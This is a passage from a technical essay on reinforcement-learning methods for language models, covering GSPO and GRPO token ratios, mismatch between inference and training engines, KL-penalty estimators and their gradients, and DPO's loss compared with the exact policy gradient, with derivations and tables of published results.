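GSPO's choice of which tokens to exclude seems to work well. When Zheng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with four mini-batches per batch, GSPO achieved higher training rewards and benchmark scores than GRPO for the same compute, while excluding about a hundred times as many tokens.

The model was a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. After one update, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same response had changed, which made token ratios fluctuate sharply. GRPO trained properly only with Routing Replay, which reuses the old policy's choice of experts. GSPO did not need it, perhaps because fluctuations in single tokens largely cancel when they are averaged.

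*HISPO* (2026) criticizes the single ratio for treating an entire reasoning trace as one unit, and *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) criticizes it for obscuring which tokens deserve credit. The second criticism is weak when all tokens already share one advantage, as in GRPO, because a token's ratio measures how far the policy has moved, not how much the token helped. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* also raises a more practical concern, that GSPO's narrow clipping limits can slow learning.

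### When the training and inference engines disagree

Even the first update on a batch is usually not quite on-policy. Developers generate responses with one program, optimized for fast inference, and compute gradients with another. The two use different numerical routines, so identical parameters give slightly different probabilities. If $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the policy as the inference engine computes it, the correct token ratio has two factors:

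$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}}_{\text{engine mismatch}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}}_{\text{staleness}}.$$

PPO and GRPO, as originally written, correct for changes in the policy since the samples were generated, but not for differences between the token probabilities computed by the inference and training engines. These differences can stop a model from improving. MiniMax found that its model's reward was not increasing, and traced the problem to large activations in the output layer. Computing that layer in 32-bit precision raised the correlation between the two engines' token probabilities from above 0.9 to above 0.99, and the reward began to rise.

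In their study of stability, Zheng and colleagues tested the two factors separately, using hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours. They trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 4,096 mathematics problems with 0/1 rewards. To enlarge the mismatch, they ran inference in 8-bit precision and training in 16-bit. Their algorithm, MiniRL, subtracts the mean reward, weights each token by the full ratio, capped at 5, and applies PPO's clipping rule only to the staleness factor.

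With one update per batch, the samples are not stale, so the ratio corrects only the mismatch between the training and inference engines. In this setting, MiniRL was stable and scored highest. Without the ratio, training soon collapsed and the policy's outputs lost their variety. Dividing by response length kept training stable but lowered the scores, which is consistent with the bias it introduces.

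They then made 2, 4 or 8 updates per batch, always with 1,024 responses per update. The runs now needed both clipping and Routing Replay. With 2 or 4 updates, leaving out either one led to an early collapse. A drawback of replay is that it trains the policy with experts that the router might no longer choose. One version replays the training engine's choices, which leaves the first update on each batch unchanged, and it did better with 2 updates. The other replays the inference engine's choices, which also reduces the mismatch between the two engines but alters every update, and it did better with 4 and 8. The stable runs reached similar peak scores whatever the number of updates, so the main problem with older samples was instability.

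Zheng and colleagues infer from the collapses without clipping that CISPO can also be unstable, since it never removes a token's gradient. But they tested MiniRL without clipping and with its weights capped at 5, and did not run CISPO.

### A derivation that ignores where the samples came from

On the account so far, old samples are a defect that ratios repair. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, reach the same update by a route that never mentions the sampling distribution. It starts from a new objective at each step, the expected reward minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the current policy $\pi_t$. The best policy for that objective is proportional to $\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$. Taking logarithms shows that, under the best policy $\pi$, the quantity

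$$a(y)=r(x,y)-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}$$

has the same value for every response. A natural loss is therefore the sum of $(a_i-a_j)^2$ over pairs of responses in a group. At the current policy the logarithms are zero, and the gradient of each squared difference is $-2\tau(r_i-r_j)(s_i-s_j)$. A descent step on the sum is, up to a constant, a step along $\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)\,s_i$. This is REINFORCE with the group mean as its baseline.

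With enough data covering all the responses, the pairwise loss has its minimum at the best policy, regardless of where the responses came from. But the algorithm takes only one step on each loss before replacing it, and the data determine the direction of that step. Yao and colleagues give a counterexample with three actions whose rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1, and which make up 30%, 60% and 10% of the data. The mean reward is 0.58, so the three logits change in proportion to −0.174, 0.132 and 0.042. The action with reward 0.8 gains most because it is common in the data. The direction is the same at every step, so the policy converges to that action instead of the best one.

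They conclude that off-policy training needs either a limit on the updates or a better choice of data, and that clipping matters in GRPO because it limits the updates. To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K with samples from older policies. Clipped REINFORCE performed almost identically with and without importance ratios, while unclipped REINFORCE collapsed. This is not very surprising with clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, since most ratios that survive clipping are close to 1. A stronger result is that the version without ratios learned faster and stayed stable when they widened the limits to 0.4 and 3. The exception was a test in which all the data came from the initial policy, where it learned faster but was less stable.

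This result doesn't necessarily contradict the Qwen team's finding that training collapses without the ratio, because the two experiments removed different corrections. Yao and colleagues removed the correction for staleness and kept the clipping. The Qwen team removed the ratio that corrected engine mismatch in a large mixture-of-experts model writing responses of up to 32,768 tokens. They made one update per batch, so their clipping rule never took effect and nothing else limited the error.

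Their view also explains why lowering the baseline can help on old data. On fresh samples, a constant baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the score $s(y)$ averages to zero. This no longer holds when old samples are used without importance ratios, and lowering the baseline by $c$ then adds $c\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}[s(y)]$ to the expected gradient. This term is the gradient of $-c\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, so it pulls the policy back toward the one that generated the data. Meta's AsymRE algorithm lowers the baseline in this way.

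Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee of improvement or convergence. Their experiments also use only data from earlier versions of the same policy, not expert demonstrations or other sources.

### Reusing a batch or delaying the sampler

Samples can become old in another way. Instead of reusing a batch, a developer can generate a fresh batch for every update but refresh the generating model only occasionally, which avoids copying the weights each time. Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization*, compare the two approaches. They use $\alpha$ for the policy that generates the responses, $\pi_k$ for the current policy and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the reward under $\alpha$. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that a new policy $\pi$ satisfies

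$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_k)\;\ge\;L_\alpha(\pi)-\frac{2(1-\sigma)}{\sigma}\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\alpha)-2\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi_k,\alpha).$$

$L_\alpha(\pi)$ is the expected GRPO advantage with full-response ratios, and TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of responses. Mroueh and colleagues read the bound as a guarantee of improvement when $\alpha$ stays close to the current policy and $\sigma$ is not too small. The factor $(1-\sigma)/\sigma$ rises from 1 at a pass rate of 0.5 to about 9 at 0.01, and they take this increase as support for leaving out prompts whose responses all earn the same reward.

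Apart from the effect of a small constant added to the variance, the right-hand side of the inequality is never positive, so it cannot guarantee an improvement. $L_\alpha(\pi)$ equals $(J(\pi)-J(\alpha))/\sigma$, which is at most $\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\alpha)/\sigma$. A reward between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the first penalty is always at least as large as $L_\alpha(\pi)$. The factor of 2 in the first penalty is larger than necessary. Replacing it with 1 keeps the inequality true and makes it informative on fresh samples.

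The experiments stand on their own. Mroueh and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K with groups of 16:

| Training | Test accuracy | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples | 45% at best | Unstable |
| Fresh samples, leaving out prompts with identical rewards | 50% | Stable |
| Generating model refreshed every 10 updates | 50% | Stable |

When all sampled responses to a prompt get the same reward, their advantages are zero, so leaving the prompt out removes only its KL penalty. In one run, reusing each batch for 10 updates slowed convergence over a single pass through the data, despite the extra updates.

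In a larger test, Mroueh and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy on MATH-500 averaged 85.2% over the run with fresh samples and 84.7% when they refreshed the generating model every 10 updates. Refreshing it less often saved little time because the whole experiment ran on one machine with eight GPUs. They expect larger savings for models spread across many machines, where copying the weights takes longer, but they did not test this.

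## The KL penalty and the gradient it produces

So far, the KL penalty has been part of the shaped reward $R=r-\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. GRPO instead adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term, which has a different gradient.

### The exact gradient

The log-ratio itself depends on $\theta$, but differentiating it only adds the average score, which is zero. For one prompt, the exact gradient of the divergence is therefore

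$$\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;s(y)\Big].$$

The KL gradient has the same form as the reward gradient, with the log-ratio in place of the reward. Subtracting $\beta$ times the log-ratio from the reward, as PPO and RLOO pipelines usually do, therefore gives the exact gradient on fresh samples. The implementation must treat the log-ratio as a constant, as it does the reward.

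In the one-logit example, the reference pass rate is $q=\sigma(\theta_{\text{ref}})$. The log-ratios of a correct and a wrong response differ by $\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}$, and the gradient of the divergence is $p(1-p)(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$. The penalized objective is stationary at $\theta=\theta_{\text{ref}}+1/\beta$, so the best policy multiplies the reference odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$.

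### Three estimates of its value

Developers also want the divergence as a number, for example to monitor how far a run has drifted. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post, discussed ways to estimate it from samples. With $\delta=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the three common estimates are

$$k_1=-\log\delta,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log\delta)^2,\qquad k_3=\delta-1-\log\delta.$$

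The first is the log-ratio itself, so its average is the divergence by definition. It is noisy, and Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that it can give a negative estimate of a quantity that is never negative. $k_2$ is never negative but has some bias. $k_3$ adds $\delta-1$, which averages to zero under the policy, so it is unbiased and never negative. For $p=0.8$ and $q=0.5$, where the true divergence is 0.193:

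| Estimate | Correct response | Wrong response | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.554 |
| $k_2$ | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.124 |
| $k_3$ | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.195 |

$k_3$ can fail badly when the policy rarely produces what the reference often produces, even though it looks like the best choice here. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that samples from a normal distribution five times narrower than the reference. The true divergence was 1.13, and $k_3$ has infinite variance in this case. In four runs of 10,000 samples, $k_3$ averaged between 0.66 and 0.98, while $k_1$ averaged between 1.12 and 1.14.

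### From a value to a gradient

A good estimate of the value need not have the right gradient. For any estimate $k$, the product rule splits the gradient of its average into two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k]=\mathbb{E}[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}[k\,s(y)].$$

Adding $k$ to the loss yields only the first part, because automatic differentiation doesn't pass through the sampling of the response. Subtracting $k$ from the reward yields only the second. Tang and Munos (2025) worked out what the first part gives for each estimate in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*.

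- $\nabla k_1=s(y)$, which averages to zero. As a loss, $k_1$ adds noise and no penalty.
- $\nabla k_2=\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})\,s(y)$, which averages to the exact gradient, although $k_2$ is the biased estimate of the value.
- $\nabla k_3=(1-\delta)\,s(y)$. The 1 contributes nothing on average, and $-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\delta\,s]=-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s]$, which is the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, the divergence in the opposite direction.

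GRPO uses $k_3$ as a loss, and Tang and Munos call the resulting penalty incidental. The term $\delta-1$ was added to $k_3$ only to reduce noise, but it supplies the entire expected gradient of the loss. Multiplying this term by any constant $\lambda$ leaves the estimate of the KL value unbiased but multiplies the expected gradient by $\lambda$.

In the one-logit example, GRPO's term is $p-q$. For $q=0.5$:

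| Use of the estimate | Expected gradient at $p=0.8$ | Expected gradient at $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward (exact) | 0.222 | 0.045 |
| $k_1$ as a loss | 0 | 0 |
| $k_2$ as a loss (exact) | 0.222 | 0.045 |
| $k_3$ as a loss (GRPO) | 0.300 | 0.490 |
| $k_3$ in the reward | −0.078 | −0.445 |

The last row is negative because putting $k_3$ in the reward gives the exact gradient minus GRPO's gradient. In this case, the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference. Using $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss adds the two gradients, which restores the exact gradient.

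GRPO's term is also noisy, because $1-\delta$ is never above 1 but has no fixed lower limit. If the policy makes a response 1,000 times more likely than the reference does, the exact gradient multiplies the response's score by 6.9 and GRPO's term multiplies it by about 1. If the policy makes it 1,000 times less likely, the factors are −6.9 and −999. At $p=0.99$ in the one-logit example, a correct response contributes 0.005 to GRPO's term and a wrong one contributes 48.5, compared with 3.9 for a wrong response under $k_2$. About 92% of groups of eight contain no wrong response, so GRPO's term is usually tiny and occasionally very large.

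### Where GRPO's penalty lets the policy settle

The two directions penalize different changes. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is large when the policy writes text that the reference almost never writes, and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ is large when the policy stops writing text that the reference does write. Suppose the policy moves half its probability onto one response that has probability $10^{-10}$ under the reference, and halves the probability of everything else. The first divergence is 10.8 and the second is 0.69. If the response's reference probability were $10^{-20}$, the first would be 22.3 and the second would not change. The difference matters when training with a reward model, which may give a high score to text that the reference almost never writes.

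Vojnovic and Yun derived the policies at which GRPO's expected update is zero, ignoring clipping. Let $A(y)$ be the average normalized advantage of response $y$ when the rest of its group comes from the same policy. Every response that the policy still produces then satisfies

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{1-A(y)/\beta},$$

so its average advantage must be below $\beta$. The exact objective instead multiplies the reference probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$.

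With one correct and one wrong response, GRPO settles where $p(1-p)=\beta(p-q)$ for groups of two and where $\sqrt{p(1-p)}=\beta(p-q)$ for very large groups. For $\beta=0.5$ the resulting pass rates are:

| Reference pass rate | Exact objective | GRPO, $G=2$ | GRPO, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

With 0/1 rewards, normalization has no effect on the objective at $G=2$, so the first two columns of results differ only because of the penalty. GRPO's penalty is much looser when the correct response is rare under the reference, and somewhat stricter when it is common. Larger groups loosen it further, because dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges the reward term but not the penalty.

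Vojnovic and Yun also prove that, however small the reference pass rate is, the settled pass rate is at least $1-\beta$ for groups of two and $1/(1+\beta^2)$ for large groups. At $\beta=0.04$, which they give as the default in Hugging Face's TRL library, these bounds are 96% and 99.8%. They infer that the trained policy may mostly reflect the reward. This isn't specific to GRPO, since the exact objective with the same $\beta$ multiplies the odds of success by $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. The bounds also don't predict where a real run will end. If the model solves a prompt once in a million attempts, a group almost never contains a success, so the reward almost never changes the policy on that prompt.

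Replacing GRPO's penalty with the exact one while keeping the normalization lets the policy approach certainty unless $\beta$ is large. With $q=0.5$ and large groups, the expected update in the one-logit example becomes $\sqrt{p(1-p)}-\beta\,p(1-p)(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$, which is positive at every pass rate unless $\beta$ exceeds about 1.5. GRPO's own penalty does stop the policy from approaching certainty, because $p-q$ doesn't shrink to zero as $p$ approaches 1.

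### Penalties applied token by token

Implementations usually compute the penalty for each token. Write $\ell_t$ for the log-ratio of token $t$, so that the log-ratio of the response is $\sum_t\ell_t$. A token cannot affect the log-ratios before it, and the exact gradient becomes

$$\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}s_t\sum_{j\ge t}\ell_j\Big].$$

A token-level reward of $-\beta\ell_t$ reproduces this gradient, because each token's return includes the penalties on later tokens. A token-level $k_2$ loss instead gives $\sum_t\ell_t\,s_t$, which omits each token's effect on later divergence. Liu and colleagues prove that $k_2$ as a loss matches $k_1$ in the reward, but they treat the whole response as one action, so the result doesn't carry over to a sum of token losses.

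For example, suppose the policy and the reference both start with A or B with equal probability. After B they are identical, and after A their divergence is 1. The exact gradient of the penalty for A's logit is $0.25\times(1-0)=0.25$, so the penalty makes A less likely. The token-level loss gives that logit a gradient of zero, because the two policies assign the same probabilities to the first token.

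GRPO's token-level term compares next-token distributions in the opposite direction, but on prefixes sampled from the policy. Tang and Munos note that the resulting gradient isn't the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

They tested the consequences by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, with the divergence as the only objective. The $k_3$ loss made little progress in reducing it. A token-level loss with the correct direction did reduce it, and the whole-response gradient reduced it faster. Either subtracting a leave-one-out baseline or dropping the log-ratios of earlier tokens made the reduction faster still. But when they trained the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with $\beta=0.001$, $k_3$ as a loss and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at the same divergence. They suggest that the policy stayed so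 close to the reference that the direction hardly mattered. That explanation fits the algebra, since $1-\delta$ and $-\log\delta$ agree to first order near $\delta=1$.

### Penalties on older samples

When PPO puts the KL penalty in the reward, the importance ratio and clipping apply to the penalty too, whereas GRPO's separate penalty term has neither. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies the missing ratio as an error once the samples come from an older policy. The penalty's value is then wrong as well as its gradient. According to PyTorch's documentation for its $k_3$ function, the result no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction when the tokens come from any source other than the current policy.

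Zhang and colleagues correct the KL term by multiplying $k_3$ by the token's importance ratio. This also corrects the gradient's direction if the optimizer differentiates the ratio, because the ratio's derivative supplies $k_3\,s$, the product-rule term that a plain loss omits. It does so even at the first update, when the ratio equals 1. In the one-logit example at $p=0.8$, $k_3\,s$ contributes −0.078 and the plain loss contributes 0.300, which add up to the exact gradient of 0.222.

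The RPG algorithm scored up to 6 points higher than DAPO on AIME 2024 and 2025. But RPG also has its own clipping rule and updates the reference policy during training, so the corrected penalty may account for only part of the gain.

### What the choice changes in training

Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on about 7,300 mathematics problems with on-policy GRPO and $\beta=0.5$. Average benchmark scores were:

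| Penalty | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.0 | 3.3 | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| None | 31.3 | 28.7 | 41.4 | 54.1 |
| $k_1$ as a loss | 30.9 | 25.3 | 41.8 | 51.5 |
| $k_2$ as a loss | 24.0 | 6.8 | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| $k_3$ as a loss | 24.1 | 8.3 | 31.4 | 25.5 |

As expected from the algebra, $k_1$ as a loss behaves much like no penalty. The two working penalties, $k_2$ and $k_3$, severely limited the models' improvement, which is unsurprising when $\beta$ is more than ten times TRL's default. $k_2$ kept the policy closer to the reference than $k_3$ did. We can't judge from these scores which penalty is better, because a stronger pull toward a weak reference lowers accuracy even when its gradient is exact.

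Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, used more moderate penalties, with $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH problems using RLOO with five fresh responses per prompt. With $k_3$ in the reward, every run collapsed completely or partly. The reversed sign in the one-logit example may explain this, though Shah and colleagues also point to the estimate's high variance. With $k_1$ as a loss, the penalty adds only noise that averages zero, but some runs still became unstable, including three of the four with Llama.

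The two stable choices were $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ as a loss. At $\beta=0.05$, the exact version scored higher by these relative margins:

| Model | Mathematics | College science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

In another test at $\beta=0.1$, using $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss also did better than using it only as a loss. Shah and colleagues conclude that unbiased gradients should be the default. But their comparison holds $\beta$ fixed, and raising $\beta$ lowered the scores of both methods. If $k_3$ as a loss restrains the policy more at the same $\beta$, a smaller $\beta$ might close the gap. A comparison at equal divergence from the reference policy, like Tang and Munos's, would show whether the gap comes from gradient bias or from this stronger restraint.

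### Training without a penalty

The KL penalty remains the most common regularizer in RLHF as of 2026, according to Lambert. Many developers leave it out when they train with verifiable rewards. The DAPO paper argues that removing it lets the policy explore further from its starting point, and the training library Prime-RL seems to have removed its KL loss.

Setting $\beta=0$ removes the KL penalty, so the choice of KL estimator no longer matters and the target is the exact gradient of the expected reward. The reference policy then matters only as the starting point for training. All policies that always answer correctly have the same expected reward, whether they keep the reference's variety or repeat one memorized solution.

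On fresh samples, the evidence favours dropping the penalty when the goal is accuracy on the training task. Liu and colleagues' models did much better without a working penalty. When Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict program inputs and outputs, the run with no penalty did best.

The results differ when the model trains on old samples. Shah and colleagues trained the same model on Countdown, a number puzzle, with generation running 5, 10 or 20 steps out of sync with training. Runs without a penalty were unstable, while $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ as a loss both kept training stable at $\beta=0.005$. All four ways of adding the penalty give biased gradients on old samples, so the benefit can't come from following the exact gradient.

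Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference with the current policy. ProRL, a method for long training runs, does this with $k_2$ as the loss. Each replacement resets the divergence to zero, so the penalty limits how fast the policy moves but no longer keeps it close to the original model.

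## DPO's loss and its gradient beside the policy gradient

DPO starts from the same objective as the other methods, expected reward minus a KL penalty, but it never estimates that objective's gradient. Instead, it turns a formula for the policy that maximizes the objective into a loss on pairs of responses.

### From the best policy to a loss on pairs

For one prompt $x$, define a new distribution by reweighting the reference policy:

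$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The normalizer $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log Z(x)+\beta\big(\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

Substituting this for the reward in the objective leaves

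$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang et al., 2024) credits this closed form to Ziebart and colleagues (2008). Rafailov and colleagues, who published DPO in 2023, had the idea of rearranging it into a formula for the reward.

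We can't sample from $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons from 1952, gets rid of it. The model gives each response a strength $e^{r}$ and assumes that a response wins a comparison with probability equal to its share of the total strength:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big).$$

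A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%. Only the difference matters, and since $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, it cancels. Putting the trained policy in place of $\pi^*$ gives the implicit reward $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ and the DPO loss for a preferred response $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$:

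$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_+)-\hat r(x,y_-)\big).$$

In the one-logit example, with a reference pass rate of 0.2 and $\beta=1$, the best pass rate is 0.405. The implicit rewards are 0.705 for a correct response and −0.295 for a wrong one. Each is below its true reward, 1 or 0, by $\log Z=0.295$, so $\log Z$ cancels when we subtract them and the difference is exactly 1.

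This is the loss used to fit a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's output. Lambert stresses that DPO therefore learns a reward model whose best policy is already known. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) considers online DPO, which collects new comparisons as it trains. It states that fitting a reward to the comparisons and then computing its best policy gives the same result as minimizing the DPO loss over the matching set of policies. This equivalence holds for exact minimization on the same data, but two approximate training runs may take different steps.

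### The factors of the gradient

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and the derivative of $\hat r(x,y)$ is $\beta\,s(y)$. One descent step on the loss therefore moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\;\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_-)-\hat r(x,y_+)\big)\;\big(s(y_+)-s(y_-)\big).$$

The difference of scores raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The sigmoid is the probability of the wrong ordering under the current implicit reward. It equals 1/2 at the start of training, when the policy and the reference are identical, then falls toward 0 for pairs that the policy has learned to rank correctly and rises toward 1 for pairs that it ranks in the wrong order by a wide margin.

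In the objective, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. In the loss, it scales the difference between the log-ratios, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. It also multiplies the whole gradient, and *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) observes that a small $\beta$ therefore suppresses the updates. At the start of training, the weight on a pair is $\beta/2$, which is 0.05 for $\beta=0.1$ and 0.005 for $\beta=0.01$, so loosening the penalty tenfold makes the first step ten times shorter under plain gradient descent. Adam largely cancels this effect.

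### The expected update on fresh pairs

To compare DPO with the policy gradient, we use the same data for both. We draw two responses $y_i$ and $y_j$ independently from the current policy, and annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model choose between them. Let $\Delta r=r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_j)$ be the true reward difference and $\Delta\hat r$ the implicit one. Let $\ell=1$ if $y_i$ wins and $\ell=0$ if $y_j$ wins.

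If $y_i$ wins, the DPO step is $\beta\,(1-\sigma(\Delta\hat r))(s_i-s_j)$. If $y_j$ wins, it is $-\beta\,\sigma(\Delta\hat r)(s_i-s_j)$. Both cases fit one expression, $\beta\,(\ell-\sigma(\Delta\hat r))(s_i-s_j)$. The average of $\ell$ is $\sigma(\Delta r)$, so the expected step for this pair is

$$\beta\,\big(\sigma(\Delta r)-\sigma(\Delta\hat r)\big)(s_i-s_j).$$

For the exact gradient, recall that RLOO with two responses averages to it and equals $\tfrac12(R_i-R_j)(s_i-s_j)$. Here the shaped reward $R$ is $r-\hat r$. Hence the exact gradient is the average over pairs of

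$$\tfrac12\,\big(\Delta r-\Delta\hat r\big)(s_i-s_j).$$

The two expressions differ only in the sigmoids and the constant. For small $u$, $\sigma(u)\approx\tfrac12+\tfrac{u}{4}$, so the DPO step is approximately $\tfrac{\beta}{4}(\Delta r-\Delta\hat r)(s_i-s_j)$, which is $\beta/2$ times the exact step. Both steps are zero for every pair when $\Delta\hat r=\Delta r$, which holds at the closed-form optimum.

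The labels also add noise. For a given pair, the coefficient of $s_i-s_j$ has a standard deviation of $\beta\sqrt{\sigma(\Delta r)\,\sigma(-\Delta r)}$, which is close to $\beta/2$ when the responses are of similar quality. For a reward difference of 0.1 at the start of training, the average coefficient is $0.025\beta$, a twentieth of its standard deviation. A method that observes the rewards directly doesn't have this noise. RLHF with a reward model pools many labels before the policy starts to train, but it introduces the reward model's own errors.

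### Where the sigmoid changes the direction

The next table gives the coefficient of $s_i-s_j$ at the start of training, in units of $\beta$. The middle column is the exact coefficient multiplied by $\beta/2$, so that the two columns agree for small differences.

| Reward difference | Exact, rescaled | DPO | DPO as a share of exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.231 | 92% |
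| 2 | 0.5 | 0.381 | 76% |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.493 | 39% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.500 | 20% |

DPO compresses large differences because a response that already wins 99% of its comparisons can hardly win more. The compression is stronger later in training. If the true difference is 6 and the implicit one has reached 4, the exact coefficient still depends on the gap of 2. DPO's coefficient depends on the gap between win rates of 99.8% and 98.2%, so it is 3% of the rescaled exact coefficient.

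On any single pair the two updates point the same way, since the sigmoid is an increasing function, but their averages over pairs can point in opposite directions. Suppose cautious answers always score 0, while bold ones score 8 with probability 0.2 and −1 otherwise. One parameter sets the log-odds of a bold answer, and half of the current answers are bold. Bold answers score 0.8 on average, so the exact gradient is $0.25\times0.8=0.2$. But they win only 41.5% of comparisons with cautious ones, because a lead of 8 moves the win probability only about twice as far from 0.5 as a deficit of 1 does. Half of all pairs contain one answer of each kind, so DPO's expected step is $0.5\times(0.415-0.5)\,\beta=-0.042\beta$, which makes bold answers rarer.

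If a policy could adjust every answer separately, both updates would still reach the same optimum, by raising the probability of only the bold answers that score 8. The disagreement matters when answers share parameters, as they do in any language model.

### A squared loss gives the exact direction

Removing the sigmoid requires the rewards themselves rather than labels. Consider the loss $(\Delta r-\Delta\hat r)^2$ on a pair. Its descent step is

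$$2\beta\,(\Delta r-\Delta\hat r)(s_i-s_j),$$

which is $4\beta$ times the exact expression. Averaged over fresh pairs, a step on this loss follows the exact gradient of the penalized objective however large the differences are.

In each round, REBEL uses this loss on pairs sampled from the current policy $\pi_t$, fitting the log-ratio differences to the reward differences by gradient descent. The resulting policy is the reference for the next round. At the first step of a round $\Delta\hat r$ is 0, so the update is RLOO with two responses. Yao and colleagues used the same squared differences to derive REINFORCE with a group mean. Later steps reuse the round's pairs, so they no longer follow the exact gradient. They still need no importance ratio for their optimum to be correct, because the best fit is $\Delta\hat r=\Delta r$ whichever policy generated the pairs.

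Gao and colleagues also connect REBEL to the natural policy gradient. Replacing the log-ratios with their linear approximation in the parameters and solving the resulting least-squares problem gives a natural-gradient step, in which each response's baseline is the reward of the other response in its pair. They suggest that the natural gradient's rescaling of the update is why REBEL outperforms RLOO. Their experiments use AdamW rather than this least-squares solution, so they don't test that explanation directly.

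They compared the losses on TL;DR summarization with Pythia models, using GPT-4 to judge the results against human-written summaries. Their iterative DPO samples its pairs as REBEL does and derives the labels from the same reward model. Win rates, in percent, were:

| Method | Training signal | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
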